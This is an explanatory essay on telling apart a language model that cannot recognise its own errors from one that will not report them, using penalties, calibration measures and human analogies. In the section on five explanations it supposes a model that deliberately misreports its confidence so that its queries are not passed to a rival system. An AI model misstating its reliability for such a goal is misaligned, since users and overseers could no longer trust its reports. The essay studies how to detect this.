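# Using incentives to test whether AI models cannot or will not report their own limits

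## How language models express doubt about their own answers

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. They tend to sound equally fluent and confident whether they are right or wrong. Researchers call a plausible but false answer a hallucination. In a number of experiments, they have tried to find out why models give such answers by changing the incentives. They raise the stated penalty for an error, or reward the model for declining to answer, and check whether its behaviour changes.

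In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025) asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of first author Adam Tauman Kalai and told it to reply with a day and month only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

Someone who asked for the birthday once would have seen only a well-formed date. Getting three different dates from three attempts shows that the model was guessing, but not what was happening inside it. Possibly nothing in the model distinguished this date from the birthdays it gets right. Or possibly some internal signal did mark the date as a guess, and the model gave it anyway, although the prompt allowed it not to. An observer who sees only the answer cannot tell which happened. The distinction matters because the model needs information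 it lacks in the first case, but needs to use or report information it already has in the second. The question is whether experiments can distinguish the two cases, and how much changing the model's incentives can help.

Newer models still hallucinate. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, the average hallucination rate on one benchmark was 71.8% for GPT-5 and 53.8% for the later GPT-5.2 Thinking.

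### Four ways to obtain a self-assessment

The most direct sign of doubt is abstention, where the model declines to answer, for example by replying "I don't know". An experimenter can detect this from the text of the reply alone. To abstain, the model needs an estimate of whether it is right, a threshold for that estimate, and behaviour that follows from comparing the two. A fault in any of these three can cause a failure to abstain.

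A test of abstention can easily measure something other than a model's knowledge of its own gaps. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023), an early example, mixed 1,032 unanswerable questions ("Are we alone in the universe...?") with 2,337 answerable ones and checked whether each reply resembled any of a set of sentences expressing uncertainty. It scored models by F1, which falls when a model fails to express doubt about an unanswerable question or expresses doubt about an answerable one. GPT-4 reached 75.47% on a sample of 100 questions, against 84.93% for two human volunteers. A model can often recognize an unanswerable question by its wording, so it can do well without any information about its own gaps. The scoring also penalizes a model for acting on such information. GPT-4 answered only 42.64% of the answerable questions correctly, and an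 honest "I don't know" on the rest would have lowered its score.

Stated confidence is the probability of being correct that a model gives in words or numbers when asked. Measuring it also needs only text, and it doesn't depend on the model deciding whether to answer. But the model has to turn whatever signal it has into a number, and a model trained on many examples of people saying "90% sure" can produce that phrase without any signal behind it. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tried training models at the AI company Anthropic to answer "With what confidence could you answer this question?" on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They had hoped that a few worked examples in the prompt would help the models apply the skill to unfamiliar kinds of question. Early trials brought no major gains, so they switched to a separate numerical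 output trained for the purpose.

A model's confidence in an answer can be measured from its token probabilities, without asking the model how sure it is. A model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words), and before each one it computes a probability for every token that could come next. If a multiple-choice question labels its options with letters, the probability of "(B)" is a measure of the model's confidence in that option. Kadavath and colleagues found these probabilities close to the actual frequency of right answers in their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, but the question format mattered a good deal. When they replaced the last option with "none of the above", the model became less accurate and its probabilities less reliable, and it chose that option too rarely even after seeing examples of its use. Confidence in free-form answers is harder to measure. "Washington"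 and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer, so the probability of either string understates the model's confidence in the fact.

Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True), which deals with the wording problem by turning any answer into a two-way choice. The model first answers the question. The experimenter then shows it the question again with that answer as a "proposed answer", asks whether it is (A) true or (B) false, and records the probability the model assigns to "true". The model has to evaluate a finished answer, which may be easier than producing one, but it does not have to say anything about itself and usually cannot tell that the proposed answer is its own. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) clustered near 50% and poorly matched how often the answers were right. Including twenty examples improved it. Showing the model five of its own attempts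 before asking about one of them also helped, at least for short answers.

Closed commercial models always allow the first two methods, since both work through ordinary text. The other two require token probabilities, which the company may not release. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a page in its developer documentation, states only that support for request settings differs by model, "particularly for newer reasoning models", which write out long working before they answer. Posts on OpenAI's forum give more detail. According to one in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, reasoning models have lacked token probabilities since the first of them, o1-preview. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users obtained them from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off, although some requests for the probabilities of alternative tokens failed. These are users' tests, and OpenAI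 can change the behaviour at any time. If they are right, an experimenter can read token probabilities from such a model only with reasoning switched off, which is not how many people use it.

Experimenters can still measure P(True) when a company releases only some of a model's probabilities. The true-or-false question has two options, so the probability of the chosen one nearly determines the probability of the other. If the company releases no probabilities, an experimenter can ask the question many times and count how often the model answers "true". Open-weight models such as DeepSeek-V3 have none of these restrictions, because anyone with the hardware can run them and inspect every number they compute.

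### Calibration, discrimination and coverage

In this invented example, a model answers ten questions and states its confidence in each answer. The answers are listed in order of confidence.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 99% | 97% | 95% | 93% | 91% | 88% | 85% | 82% | 78% | 72% |
| Outcome | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

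A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. This model's average confidence is 88%, but only five of its ten answers are right, so it is overconfident by 38 percentage points. Researchers also sort answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The five most confident answers average 95% confidence and four are right, a gap of 15 points. The other five average 81% and only one is right, so the gap is much larger in the less confident group, at 61 points.

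Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the average confidence. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Five right and five wrong answers make 25 such pairs. Answer 4 is wrong but has higher confidence than answers 5 and 6, which are right. In the other 23 pairs, the right answer has higher confidence, so the AUROC is 23/25, or 0.92. A perfect ranking would give 1, and confidence unrelated to correctness would give 0.5.

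This model is badly overconfident but still ranks its answers well. Subtracting 38 points from every confidence value would lower the average to 50%, in line with its accuracy, and leave the AUROC at 0.92 because the order would not change. Calibration would still be imperfect, since the top five answers would average 57% confidence and four of the five are right. A model can also be well calibrated but rank its answers poorly. If it gave 50% confidence to all ten answers and got five right, it would be perfectly calibrated on this set, but its AUROC would be 0.5 if ties count as half, and its confidence would be useless for picking out the errors. Discrimination matters more than calibration for judging whether a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

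Real models show the same split. Kadavath and colleagues trained their separate output, which predicts whether the model will answer a question correctly, on trivia alone and then tested it on arithmetic. It ranked the arithmetic questions well, with an AUROC of 0.928. But its Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, was 0.194, not far from the 0.25 that a constant "50%" would get. After training on several kinds of question, including arithmetic, the Brier score fell to 0.042 and the AUROC rose to 0.987. They also tested models after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people prefer. Those models' token probabilities looked very poorly calibrated, but applying the same flattening adjustment on three different tests largely corrected them. The training had distorted the level of confidence but kept much of the information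 about which answers were likely to be correct. These models date from 2022, and Kadavath and colleagues expected that heavier reinforcement learning might do damage that no such adjustment could undo.

A model can get a high AUROC by recognising questions that are hard for everybody, so good discrimination alone does not show self-knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues tested two models with roughly equal ability but different training data, and found that each was slightly better at predicting its own successes than the other's.

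Coverage is the share of questions a model answers rather than declines. If the model in the table declined whenever its confidence was below 87%, it would answer six questions and get five right. Its coverage would fall from 100% to 60%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered would rise from 50% to 83%. The gain comes entirely from how the model's confidence ranks its answers. The model that assigns 50% confidence to every answer could only choose four questions to decline at random, so its accuracy on the remaining six would not change on average.

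### Why accuracy-only grading rewards guessing

A model that can rank its answers this well could decline to give the worst ones, but the usual way of grading does not reward it for doing so. Most benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Under that rule, the model in the table scores five points by answering everything. If it declines to answer when its confidence is below 87%, it avoids four errors and still scores five. If it raises that threshold to 90%, it also gives up answer 6, which is correct, and its score drops to four, even though it makes one error instead of five.

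Let p be the probability that the model's best guess is correct. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns zero, guessing has an expected score of p and abstaining has a score of zero. Guessing therefore never has the lower expected score, and it has the higher one whenever the model has any chance of being right. Even a random guess at a birthday, which is right about once in 365 tries, has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the better choice under this scoring, whatever the test-taker believes about which answer is correct. They assume that some available answer earns the point, so p for the best guess is always above zero and abstaining is always strictly worse.

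The argument does not depend on the size of p. A test-taker that knows it is guessing and one that does not know should both answer every question. An observer therefore cannot use an accuracy-only benchmark to tell which kind of model produced the answers, even if the model responds perfectly to its incentives.

Results from two of OpenAI's smaller models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, show what accuracy scores leave out. The figures come from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post accompanying the paper.

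| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

The older o4-mini is slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini across all questions, but it makes nearly three times as many errors. gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 48% of the questions and got about 46% of those right, while o4-mini answered 99% and got about 24% of those right. Either gpt-5-thinking-mini declined mostly questions it would have got wrong, or it could have answered nearly twice as many correctly as o4-mini if it had tried them all. The first explanation seems more likely, since both models are small. The table doesn't show whether o4-mini had any sign of which of its answers were guesses.

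How much benchmark grading shapes models is less certain than the arithmetic. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies from 1 to 10, and its rubric may score "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains a hallucination. Several of the ten also use a language model as the grader, which will sometimes mark a confident but wrong guess as correct, slightly raising the expected score from guessing. Developers want high scores on these tests, so they have a reason to prefer models that guess. If they also use the same one-or-zero score as the reward in training, the training directly encourages the model to guess.

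This evidence does not show how much of the guessing comes from the incentive. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, and a model can guess because it learned from text in which questions usually get answers. The abstentions of gpt-5-thinking-mini also show that a developer can make a model much more cautious without any change to the leaderboards. To discourage guessing, India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT deducted marks for wrong answers, so a candidate did better to leave a question blank unless the chance of being right was high enough. An experimenter can put the same kind of rule in a model's prompt.

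## What "unable" and "unwilling" mean for a model

Suppose an experimenter writes a penalty for wrong answers into the prompt and the model keeps guessing. The model may still be able to tell when it is guessing, because some of the possible reasons for ignoring a penalty are compatible with it having all the information it needs.

### Five explanations of one wrong answer

In a hypothetical case, a user asks a model what year a small town's railway station opened. Under the scoring rule in the prompt, a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three, and "I don't know" scores zero. The model replies "1884", but the station opened in 1879.

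Under this scoring, answering has a positive expected score only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right. At exactly 75%, it would gain one point three times in four and lose three points the fourth time, for an average of zero. The reply "1884" therefore implies a claim about the model itself, that it is more than 75% likely to be right. The model may have no grounds for that confidence, and five different explanations could account for the reply.

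*Missing information* means that nothing in the model distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose every web page in the training data that mentioned the station gave 1884, all copying one local historian's mistake. The model would have learned the wrong year the same way it learned thousands of right ones, and its internal state while answering would look no different. A wild guess is a poorer example because guessing usually produces some sign of unreliability. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for one birthday, the variation was such a sign, whether or not the model could use it.

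*Inaccessible information* means that such a signal exists inside the model but cannot affect what the model reports or chooses. For example, a researcher might train a small separate program on the numbers the model computes internally and find that this program flags 1884 as a likely error. Yet the model states 95% confidence both in 1884 and in its correct answers about other stations, and it never declines either kind of question in any format the researcher tries.

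With a *misapplied rule*, the model has a usable estimate but fails to compare it correctly with the threshold, here 75%. It puts its confidence in 1884 at 60%, which is about right for questions of this kind. It then reasons that it should answer because it is more likely to be right than wrong, but answering at 60% loses 0.6 points on average.

A model with a *fixed habit* could use its estimate, but training has made it answer regardless of the stakes. This model also puts its confidence at 60%. If the user asks whether a student who is 60% sure should answer under the same scoring, it correctly advises leaving the question blank. But it still answers the station question itself, even when the penalty rises to 30 points and then to 300.

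*Deliberate misreporting* means that the model represents its limits and misstates them because this serves some goal. For example, the company running the model might pass a question to a rival system whenever the model's stated confidence falls below 80%. The model would then report 95% confidence in its answer, 1884, but only 60% in the same answer when nothing depends on the number.

Missing information, inaccessible information and a misapplied rule are all kinds of inability. The model lacks an estimate in the first case, a way to express the estimate in words or choices in the second, and a correct way to act on it in the third. A fixed habit is unwillingness only in a weak sense, because the model could behave differently under some conditions but need not have a preference for giving a false impression. "Unwilling" usually implies a preference, and deliberate misreporting is the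 only one of the five explanations that requires anything like one. Different explanations can fit the same model on different questions, so a conclusion about one set of questions may not apply to another.

### Competence, performance and trying

Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, which is what a system has the capacity to do, from performance, which is what it does on a given occasion. Harding and Sharadin (2024) illustrate this in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* with an invented expert, Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. Kevin may fail when he is distracted or the light is bad, but he still has the skill. Similarly, a language model's performance can change greatly with conditions such as the wording of the prompt and the procedure for picking each token from the model's probabilities, even though the model itself stays the same.

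A model's failure to admit ignorance under one prompt is therefore weak evidence that it can't. One remedy is to say that a model can do something if it reliably does it under some conditions. Harding and Sharadin believe most people who build and test models use roughly this definition, but they reject it because it counts coincidental success as ability. Kevin might have memorised the labels of the vases in the test, or he might be sorting vases by wear in a collection where the forgeries happen to be worn. Likewise, a model that follows an instruction to output 57 whatever the question will answer 23 + 34 correctly without adding anything. A model that spots unanswerable questions by their wording can similarly seem to detect gaps in its knowledge.

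Harding and Sharadin's alternative adapts the conditional account of ability, which philosophers have debated since the early twentieth century. In the simplest form of that account, someone can do X if she would succeed when she tried. Harding and Sharadin propose that a model can do X if, under some background conditions and across many questions, it reliably succeeds at X whenever its output is best explained by its being directed at X.

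"Trying" here means only that the output is directed at X in this explanatory sense, and does not require a will or a desire. Harding and Sharadin offer a behavioural test. An output counts as an attempt at X if it changes when the experimenter changes something that matters to X, but not when the change is irrelevant to X. If a model is trying to add 23 and 34, replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, but replacing the plus sign with "the sum of" should not. The answer doesn't have to be correct to count as an attempt.

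An experimenter can adapt the same test to stated confidence by replacing a question the model gets right nine times in ten with one it gets right one time in ten. If the stated confidence stays at 95%, the model was not trying, in this sense, to report its reliability. It may have been writing the number that people tend to write in such sentences. If the model is trying to report its reliability, rewording a question without changing the model's success rate should also leave its confidence roughly unchanged.

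Harding and Sharadin's procedure discards outputs that aren't attempts and judges ability on the rest, so a model that answers "95%" to every question leaves nothing to judge. A model with no information about its reliability may behave this way, and so may a model with excellent information and a fixed habit. On the conditional account, the two differ because only the second would succeed if it tried, but their behaviour doesn't show which is which. For cases of this kind, where a model tries on only a narrow range of questions, Harding and Sharadin advise caution about ability claims and suggest that success might have to be defined by what happens inside the model.

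Failed attempts are more informative. Suppose a model's confidence varies from question to question and stays steady when a question is reworded, but is no higher for its right answers than for its wrong ones. By the behavioural test, this model is trying to assess itself and failing, which is evidence of inability, at least under those conditions.

Whether a model counts as "unable" also depends on which ability the experimenter has in mind. The model that misapplies the rule can report its confidence well but can't act on it correctly under a scoring rule, and its failures there may look like real attempts. For instance, it might answer when it is 60% confident and abstain at 40%, when it should abstain at both. Such a model knows its limits, although its score would suffer much as if it didn't.

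### A model trained never to say "I don't know"

Suppose a developer penalises every reply that says "I don't know", or anything similar, until the model stops giving such replies. Is the model now unable to admit ignorance, or unwilling?

Harding and Sharadin discuss a similar case, in which developers use human preferences to train a model not to produce hate speech. They argue that this training usually leaves the ability in place and reduces how often the model tries to exercise it. Their evidence is that a little further training undoes the change and suitable prompts get around it. By that reasoning, the model that has stopped saying "I don't know" has a fixed habit but could still admit ignorance, and would do so under an unusual enough prompt.

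They then imagine training that works perfectly, so that no prompt ever brings the behaviour back. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but it can never try, so it seems odd to say it has the ability. The conditional account faces the same objection when applied to people, since a person might be sure to succeed if she tried and yet be incapable of trying.

One amendment they consider is to check whether any action that would bring about the result is practically available. For a model that only writes text, they suggest measuring availability by the total probability the model gives to all the strings that would count as that action. If "I don't know", "I'm not sure" and every similar phrase have a combined probability of one in a million, then admitting ignorance in words is not practically available. The same model might still choose an option labelled "(E) decline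 to answer", or write "20%" when asked for a number. In that case, training has made those phrases practically unavailable, but the model can still express doubt in other ways.

If a signal still exists but training has closed every route from it to a report or choice, the fixed habit has become inaccessible information. The difference between these two explanations is a matter of degree, and depends on how unusual a prompt has to be, or how much retraining it takes, before the model expresses its doubt. Harding and Sharadin suggest that the computing power needed to retrain a model until it shows an ability could measure how hard the ability is to elicit. However, they count the retrained model as a new model, so its behaviour is only indirect evidence about the old one.

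A company could get the same result without changing the model, by using a filter that blocks any reply admitting ignorance. On Harding and Sharadin's account, the model keeps its general ability to admit ignorance but cannot use it in that product. The user sees no difference, but a researcher who had tested only the product could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model lacks the general ability.

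Fixed habit and deliberate misreporting are harder to tell apart. If human raters preferred confident answers during training, the model's confident tone exists because it won approval. In one sense the tone serves a purpose, as colouring that hides a moth does. Philosophers disagree about whether explaining something by its purpose depends on this kind of history or on a present state of the agent, such as an intention. Deliberate misreporting requires a present state. The model must represent both its limits and the goal that misreporting them serves, and both representations must help produce the reply. A history of rewarded overconfidence is not enough, because it could equally have produced a habit.

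Missing and inaccessible information are easy to tell apart in theory, but no search can fully establish that a model has no internal signal of its errors, because the researcher may have looked in the wrong place. Finding a signal isn't decisive either, since it may only indicate that a question is hard for everybody.

### Paying people to admit their limits

Psychologists and neurologists faced the same problem with people long before language models existed. Some patients who are paralysed on the left side after damage to the right half of the brain insist that they can move their left arm, a condition called anosognosia. These patients might know about the paralysis but can't bear to admit it. The neurologist V. S. Ramachandran tested this possibility in work from 1995 by offering patients prizes.

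*Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, a set of university lecture notes, describes an experiment in which patients chose between a task that needs two hands, such as tying a shoe, and a task that needs one, such as stacking blocks. The two-handed task had the larger prize, for example $5 against $2. A patient who knew about the paralysis would do better to choose the one-handed task. The patients with anosognosia chose the two-handed task, failed repeatedly, showed no frustration and did not learn from the failures. Control patients, who had also had right-hemisphere strokes and tended to neglect their left side, chose the one-handed task.

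The prizes let us estimate how confident the patients were. Someone who cares only about the money should pick the $5 task if the chance of completing it is above 40%, since 40% of $5 is $2. Picking it therefore suggests that these patients put their chances above 40%, when the true figure was close to zero. This choice is evidence against the idea that they privately knew about the paralysis and were saving face, unless saving face was worth more to them than the $2 they gave up. The control patients' choices show that the prizes and tasks could reveal awareness in patients who had it.

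The choice does not show that the information was missing. In another experiment from the same lecture notes, ice-cold water in a patient's left ear made the denial disappear for a time. She then admitted, without surprise, that her arm had been paralysed for a while, so her brain seems to have stored the fact all along. Eight hours later, she claimed to have said that she was not paralysed. This looks like information she had but could not access, and offering money had not revealed it. The notes also mention patients who deny their own paralysis but show no denial when asked which tasks the doctor could do with the same condition. Cocchini et al. later drew on Ramachandran's study to design a less direct test, which asks patients to judge how difficult various movements are rather than how disabled they are.

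Healthy people misjudge themselves too, especially when they perform badly. *Skill and self-knowledge* describes a well-known result in which people who scored around the 12th percentile on a logic test ranked themselves, on average, at the 68th. One explanation is that judging an answer takes the same knowledge as producing it, so people who lack that knowledge can't see their errors. The equivalent in a model would be missing information. In *Why the unskilled are unaware*, Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues (2008) considered another explanation, that poor performers are unwilling to judge themselves accurately because the truth is unpleasant. They reasoned that if this were so, paying people for accuracy should reduce the error.

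Forty-six people recruited at a shooting competition took a ten-question gun safety test for $5. Some could earn $10 instead if their average confidence came within 5% of their score.

Participants overestimated the chance that their answers were right by 28 percentage points on average, and the offer did not make them more accurate. If anything, the weakest performers became more overconfident with money at stake, though this difference was not statistically significant for the confidence ratings.

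In case $5 was too little, Ehrlinger and colleagues repeated the experiment with 57 students, a 20-question logic test and a pile of hundred-dollar bills in plain view. After the test, students in the incentive group learned that they would receive $100 for estimating their score exactly and a smaller prize for coming within 5%. Students overestimated their scores by 1.42 questions on average. The offer made no significant difference overall or among the weakest students, and nobody won the $100.

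It is not very surprising that nobody won, since someone who knew only that each of 20 answers had a 60% chance of being right would name the exact score about 18% of the time. The stronger evidence against unwillingness is that the money did not shrink the overestimates. But the bottom quarter consisted of about eight people in the gun study and 16 in the logic study, split between the paid and unpaid groups, so the studies could have missed a moderate effect. Neither study included people whom the money did make more accurate, which would have shown that the offer could work. Ehrlinger and colleagues cite earlier research in which payment improved judgments on other tasks, but that is weaker support than Ramachandran's control patients provide.

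Other psychologists read the evidence differently. In *Unskilled and Don't Want to Be Aware of It*, Kim, Chiu and Bregant (2015) changed how personally relevant a task seemed to participants after they had finished it but before they estimated their performance. Poor performers overestimated themselves less when the task seemed less relevant to them. Lack of skill alone can't explain this change, because their skill at the task was already fixed. *Skill and self-knowledge* also disputes the idea that poor performers lack insight as well as skill. And some critics attribute much of the pattern to statistics. If everyone's self-estimates are noisy and drift towards an above-average figure, the lowest scorers will overestimate themselves the most, even if they have no particular lack of insight and no motive to do so. The experiments with money make one simple form of unwillingness less likely,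 but they don't settle why poor performers misjudge themselves.

### Scores below chance

Payment tests look for hidden knowledge by offering a reward. Clinicians who suspect a patient is faking memory loss can look for it in the pattern of errors instead. An examiner shows the patient 50 pictures, then pairs each one with a new picture and asks which of the two the patient has seen. Someone who remembers nothing and guesses will get about 25 right, and has about a 0.3% chance of getting 15 or fewer. A patient who scores that low has very probably recognised many of the pictures and chosen the new ones instead.

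Such a score rules out missing information, since a patient needs as much information to avoid the right answer as to find it. It does not prove intent, because a patient who misunderstood the instructions and pointed to the new pictures would get the same score. A score of about 25 doesn't show that the memory is missing, because a patient who fakes memory loss by tossing a coin will score about the same as one who remembers nothing.

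A model can score below chance without hiding any knowledge if the test is full of questions with tempting wrong answers. Many people who have never learned the capital of Australia would pick Sydney over Canberra, and a model that has learned popular misconceptions from its training data would do the same. The pictures avoid this problem because the new picture in a pair is no more tempting than the old one. An experimenter could get a similar effect by putting random code words in a prompt and asking the model which of two words appeared there.

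The same argument applies to confidence. If a model's stated confidence is consistently higher for its wrong answers than for its right ones, with an AUROC of 0.2, reversing the ranking would give 0.8. The stated confidence must therefore depend on something related to correctness, but the model need not be concealing a judgment about each answer. It might be confident on questions that invite a common misconception and doubtful on obscure ones that it happens to get right.

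### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Experimenters could assume that students want $100, but they need evidence that points in a prompt motivate a model at all, which is still an open question. Harding and Sharadin also warn that models are too opaque for experimenters to make the assumptions they make about human subjects. For example, we assume that a person who says "I'm 90% sure" understands what she is being asked for, even if she is exaggerating, but we can't assume this of a model.

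In other respects models are much easier to study. Ehrlinger and colleagues had to compare paid people with unpaid people, because a person's first attempt at a test can affect the second. An experimenter can give a model the same question thousands of times, with and without a penalty, and the model won't remember earlier attempts. If the model is open-weight, the experimenter can also read and alter its internal numbers, whereas Ramachandran could intervene only with cold water.

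People and models differ most in what it means when an incentive has no effect. Ehrlinger and colleagues assumed that people who were merely unwilling to judge themselves accurately would do so for enough money, so they took the lack of change as evidence of inability. That assumption is reasonable for someone protecting her pride, because enough money can outweigh it. But a model with a fixed habit of answering will answer whether the penalty is 3 points or 300, even if it has a good estimate of its own reliability and could report it in another format.

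## What a change of incentive can and cannot show

When an experimenter raises the penalty for wrong answers, a model that maximises its score and can accurately estimate its chance of being right should start declining some questions. A short calculation gives the penalty at which it should decline each one.

### When answering pays

Let p again be the probability that the model's answer is correct. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining scores zero, the expected score for answering is

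p − (1 − p)L = p(1 + L) − L

which is above zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L). This value is the threshold, t. Penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 give thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%.

The threshold rises more slowly as the penalty grows. Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 moves it by 50 percentage points, but raising it from 9 to 99 moves it by only 9. A tenfold increase in the penalty may therefore change the right decision on very few questions.

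Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, derive the same threshold and calculate how many points a model loses by ignoring it. A model that makes the wrong choice between answering and abstaining loses, on average, (1 + L) times the distance between p and t. In the railway station example, where the penalty was 3, answering at 60% confidence lost 0.6 points on average, but answering at 74% would have lost only 0.04. Mistakes close to the threshold hardly affect the score, so they are weak evidence that a model is ignoring the rule.

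Rewarding abstention has the same effect as penalizing errors. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a 2026 follow-up in *Nature* to the paper by Kalai and colleagues, uses a scoring rule that gives 1 for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error. Answering has an expected score of p, so it is better than abstaining when p is greater than t. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives the penalty version, in which a right answer still scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and an error scores −t/(1 − t), which equals −L. Shifting and stretching the scale in this way doesn't change which expected score is higher, so the best decision on every question stays the same.

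The two versions are equivalent for a test-taker that cares only about its expected score. A language model also responds to wording, and describing a 9-point penalty for errors might affect it differently from describing 90% credit for abstaining. The threshold and penalty in a prompt also have to agree. The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues pairs a threshold of 75% with a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 67%, so a prompt with both numbers would give contradictory instructions to a model that was 70% sure.

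Many tests that deduct marks for errors never tell the model about the penalty. No single rule for when to answer is best for every penalty. If a correct answer earns 1 point, answering at 60% confidence gains points on average when the penalty is 1 and loses them when it is 9. Stating the penalty in the prompt lets one model do well under both penalties and lets an experimenter check whether the model adjusts when the penalty changes.

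The rule is much older than language models. Chow (1957) studied when machines that read characters on documents such as cheques should refuse to name a character. The classic source is Chow's later paper on pattern recognition in general, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Under Chow's rule, the machine computes a probability for each possible label and rejects the item if the highest probability is below a threshold. No other rule makes fewer errors for the same number of rejections.

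That result assumes that the probabilities are exactly right. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, show that when the probabilities contain errors, a separate threshold for each class can give a better trade-off than a single threshold. A language model that is overconfident about football and underconfident about chemistry will answer too many football questions and decline too many chemistry questions, even if it compares every estimate correctly with the threshold. A low score under a penalty can therefore come from bad estimates as well as from bad decisions.

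### Criterion and sensitivity

Signal detection theory is a standard way for psychologists to separate how readily someone says "yes" from how well they can tell when "yes" is correct. In the theory, an observer deciding whether a faint light appeared receives noisy evidence and says "yes" if it is strong enough. The criterion is how much evidence the observer requires. Sensitivity is how well the evidence separates trials with a light from trials without one. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, call this distinction central to the theory.

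For a model deciding whether to answer, the "light" is its answer being correct, the evidence is its confidence, and saying "yes" means giving the answer. Its hit rate, H, is the share of its correct answers that it gives rather than withholds, and its false alarm rate, F, is the share of its wrong answers that it gives. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains that the usual measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A model that is equally likely to give its right and wrong answers has a d′ of zero, however often it abstains.

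Changing the stakes should move the criterion but leave sensitivity the same. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives a formula for the criterion that maximizes reward at a given sensitivity, based on how common each case is and the reward or penalty for each outcome. Under the scoring rule above, the odds that an answer is right, p/(1 − p), must be greater than L for answering to be worthwhile, or equivalently p > L/(1 + L). Raising the penalty raises the threshold for answering but gives the model no new evidence about which answers are right.

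People move their criteria in the right direction but not far enough. *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* reports an experiment with about 200 participants in each condition. In every condition, including those with unequal rewards, participants shifted their criteria, but by less than would have earned them the most. A model that adjusts too little may therefore still have good information about its answers.

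### One hundred questions and three models

Three invented models each face the same 100 questions and would get 62 right if they answered them all. Model A has 95% confidence in 40 of its answers, 60% in another 30 and 20% in the last 30. It is calibrated, so 38, 18 and 6 of these answers are right. Model B has an accurate estimate of its overall accuracy on such questions but cannot distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, so it puts 62% confidence in every answer. A and B both follow the threshold rule. Model C has the same information as A but always answers.

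| | Answered, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 1 | Answered, penalty 9 | Score, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 42 | 40 | 20 |
| Model B | 100 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Model C | 100 | 24 | 100 | −280 |

With a penalty of 1, the threshold is 50%. A declines the 30 questions where it has only 20% confidence, gets 56 right and 14 wrong, and scores 42. B answers everything because its 62% confidence is above the threshold. It gets 62 right and 38 wrong and scores 24, and C does the same. With a penalty of 9, the threshold is 90%. A answers only its 40 most confident questions, gets 38 right and 2 wrong, and scores 38 − 18 = 20. B now declines everything, while C still answers everything and loses 342 points on its 38 errors.

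B's abstention rate rises from 0% to 100%, A's rises from 30% to 60%, and C's stays at 0%. An experimenter who used the size of the change to measure self-knowledge would rank B first and C last. But B has no self-knowledge about any single question, and C has as much as A. The scores are misleading too, because B scores 280 points higher than C when the penalty is 9.

If the experimenter instead offered 0.9 points for abstaining, the three models would score 92, 90 and 62. The order would be the same, but A's lead over B would shrink from 20 points to 2. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports some results on both scales because the amount a model can gain over declining everything shrinks as the threshold rises.

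A's behaviour also shows a weakness of d′, which can rise even when a model's information has not improved. With a penalty of 1, A gives 56 of its 62 right answers and 14 of its 38 wrong ones, so d′ is 1.6. With a penalty of 9, it gives 38 right answers and 2 wrong ones, so d′ is 1.9. This happens because the formula assumes that confidence follows two bell curves of equal width, but A's confidence takes only three values. AUROC doesn't depend on that assumption and is 0.86 for both penalties. However, calculating it requires a confidence value for each answer, which an experimenter who sees only A's choices doesn't have.

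Testing many thresholds would reveal much more than testing two. As the threshold rises from 0% to 100%, A declines 30 questions once the threshold passes 20%, another 30 at 60% and the last 40 at 95%. B declines everything at 62%. Chow showed that in an optimal system we can calculate the error rate from the rejections alone. For A, the three steps imply 24, 12 and 2 errors, which add up to the correct total of 38.

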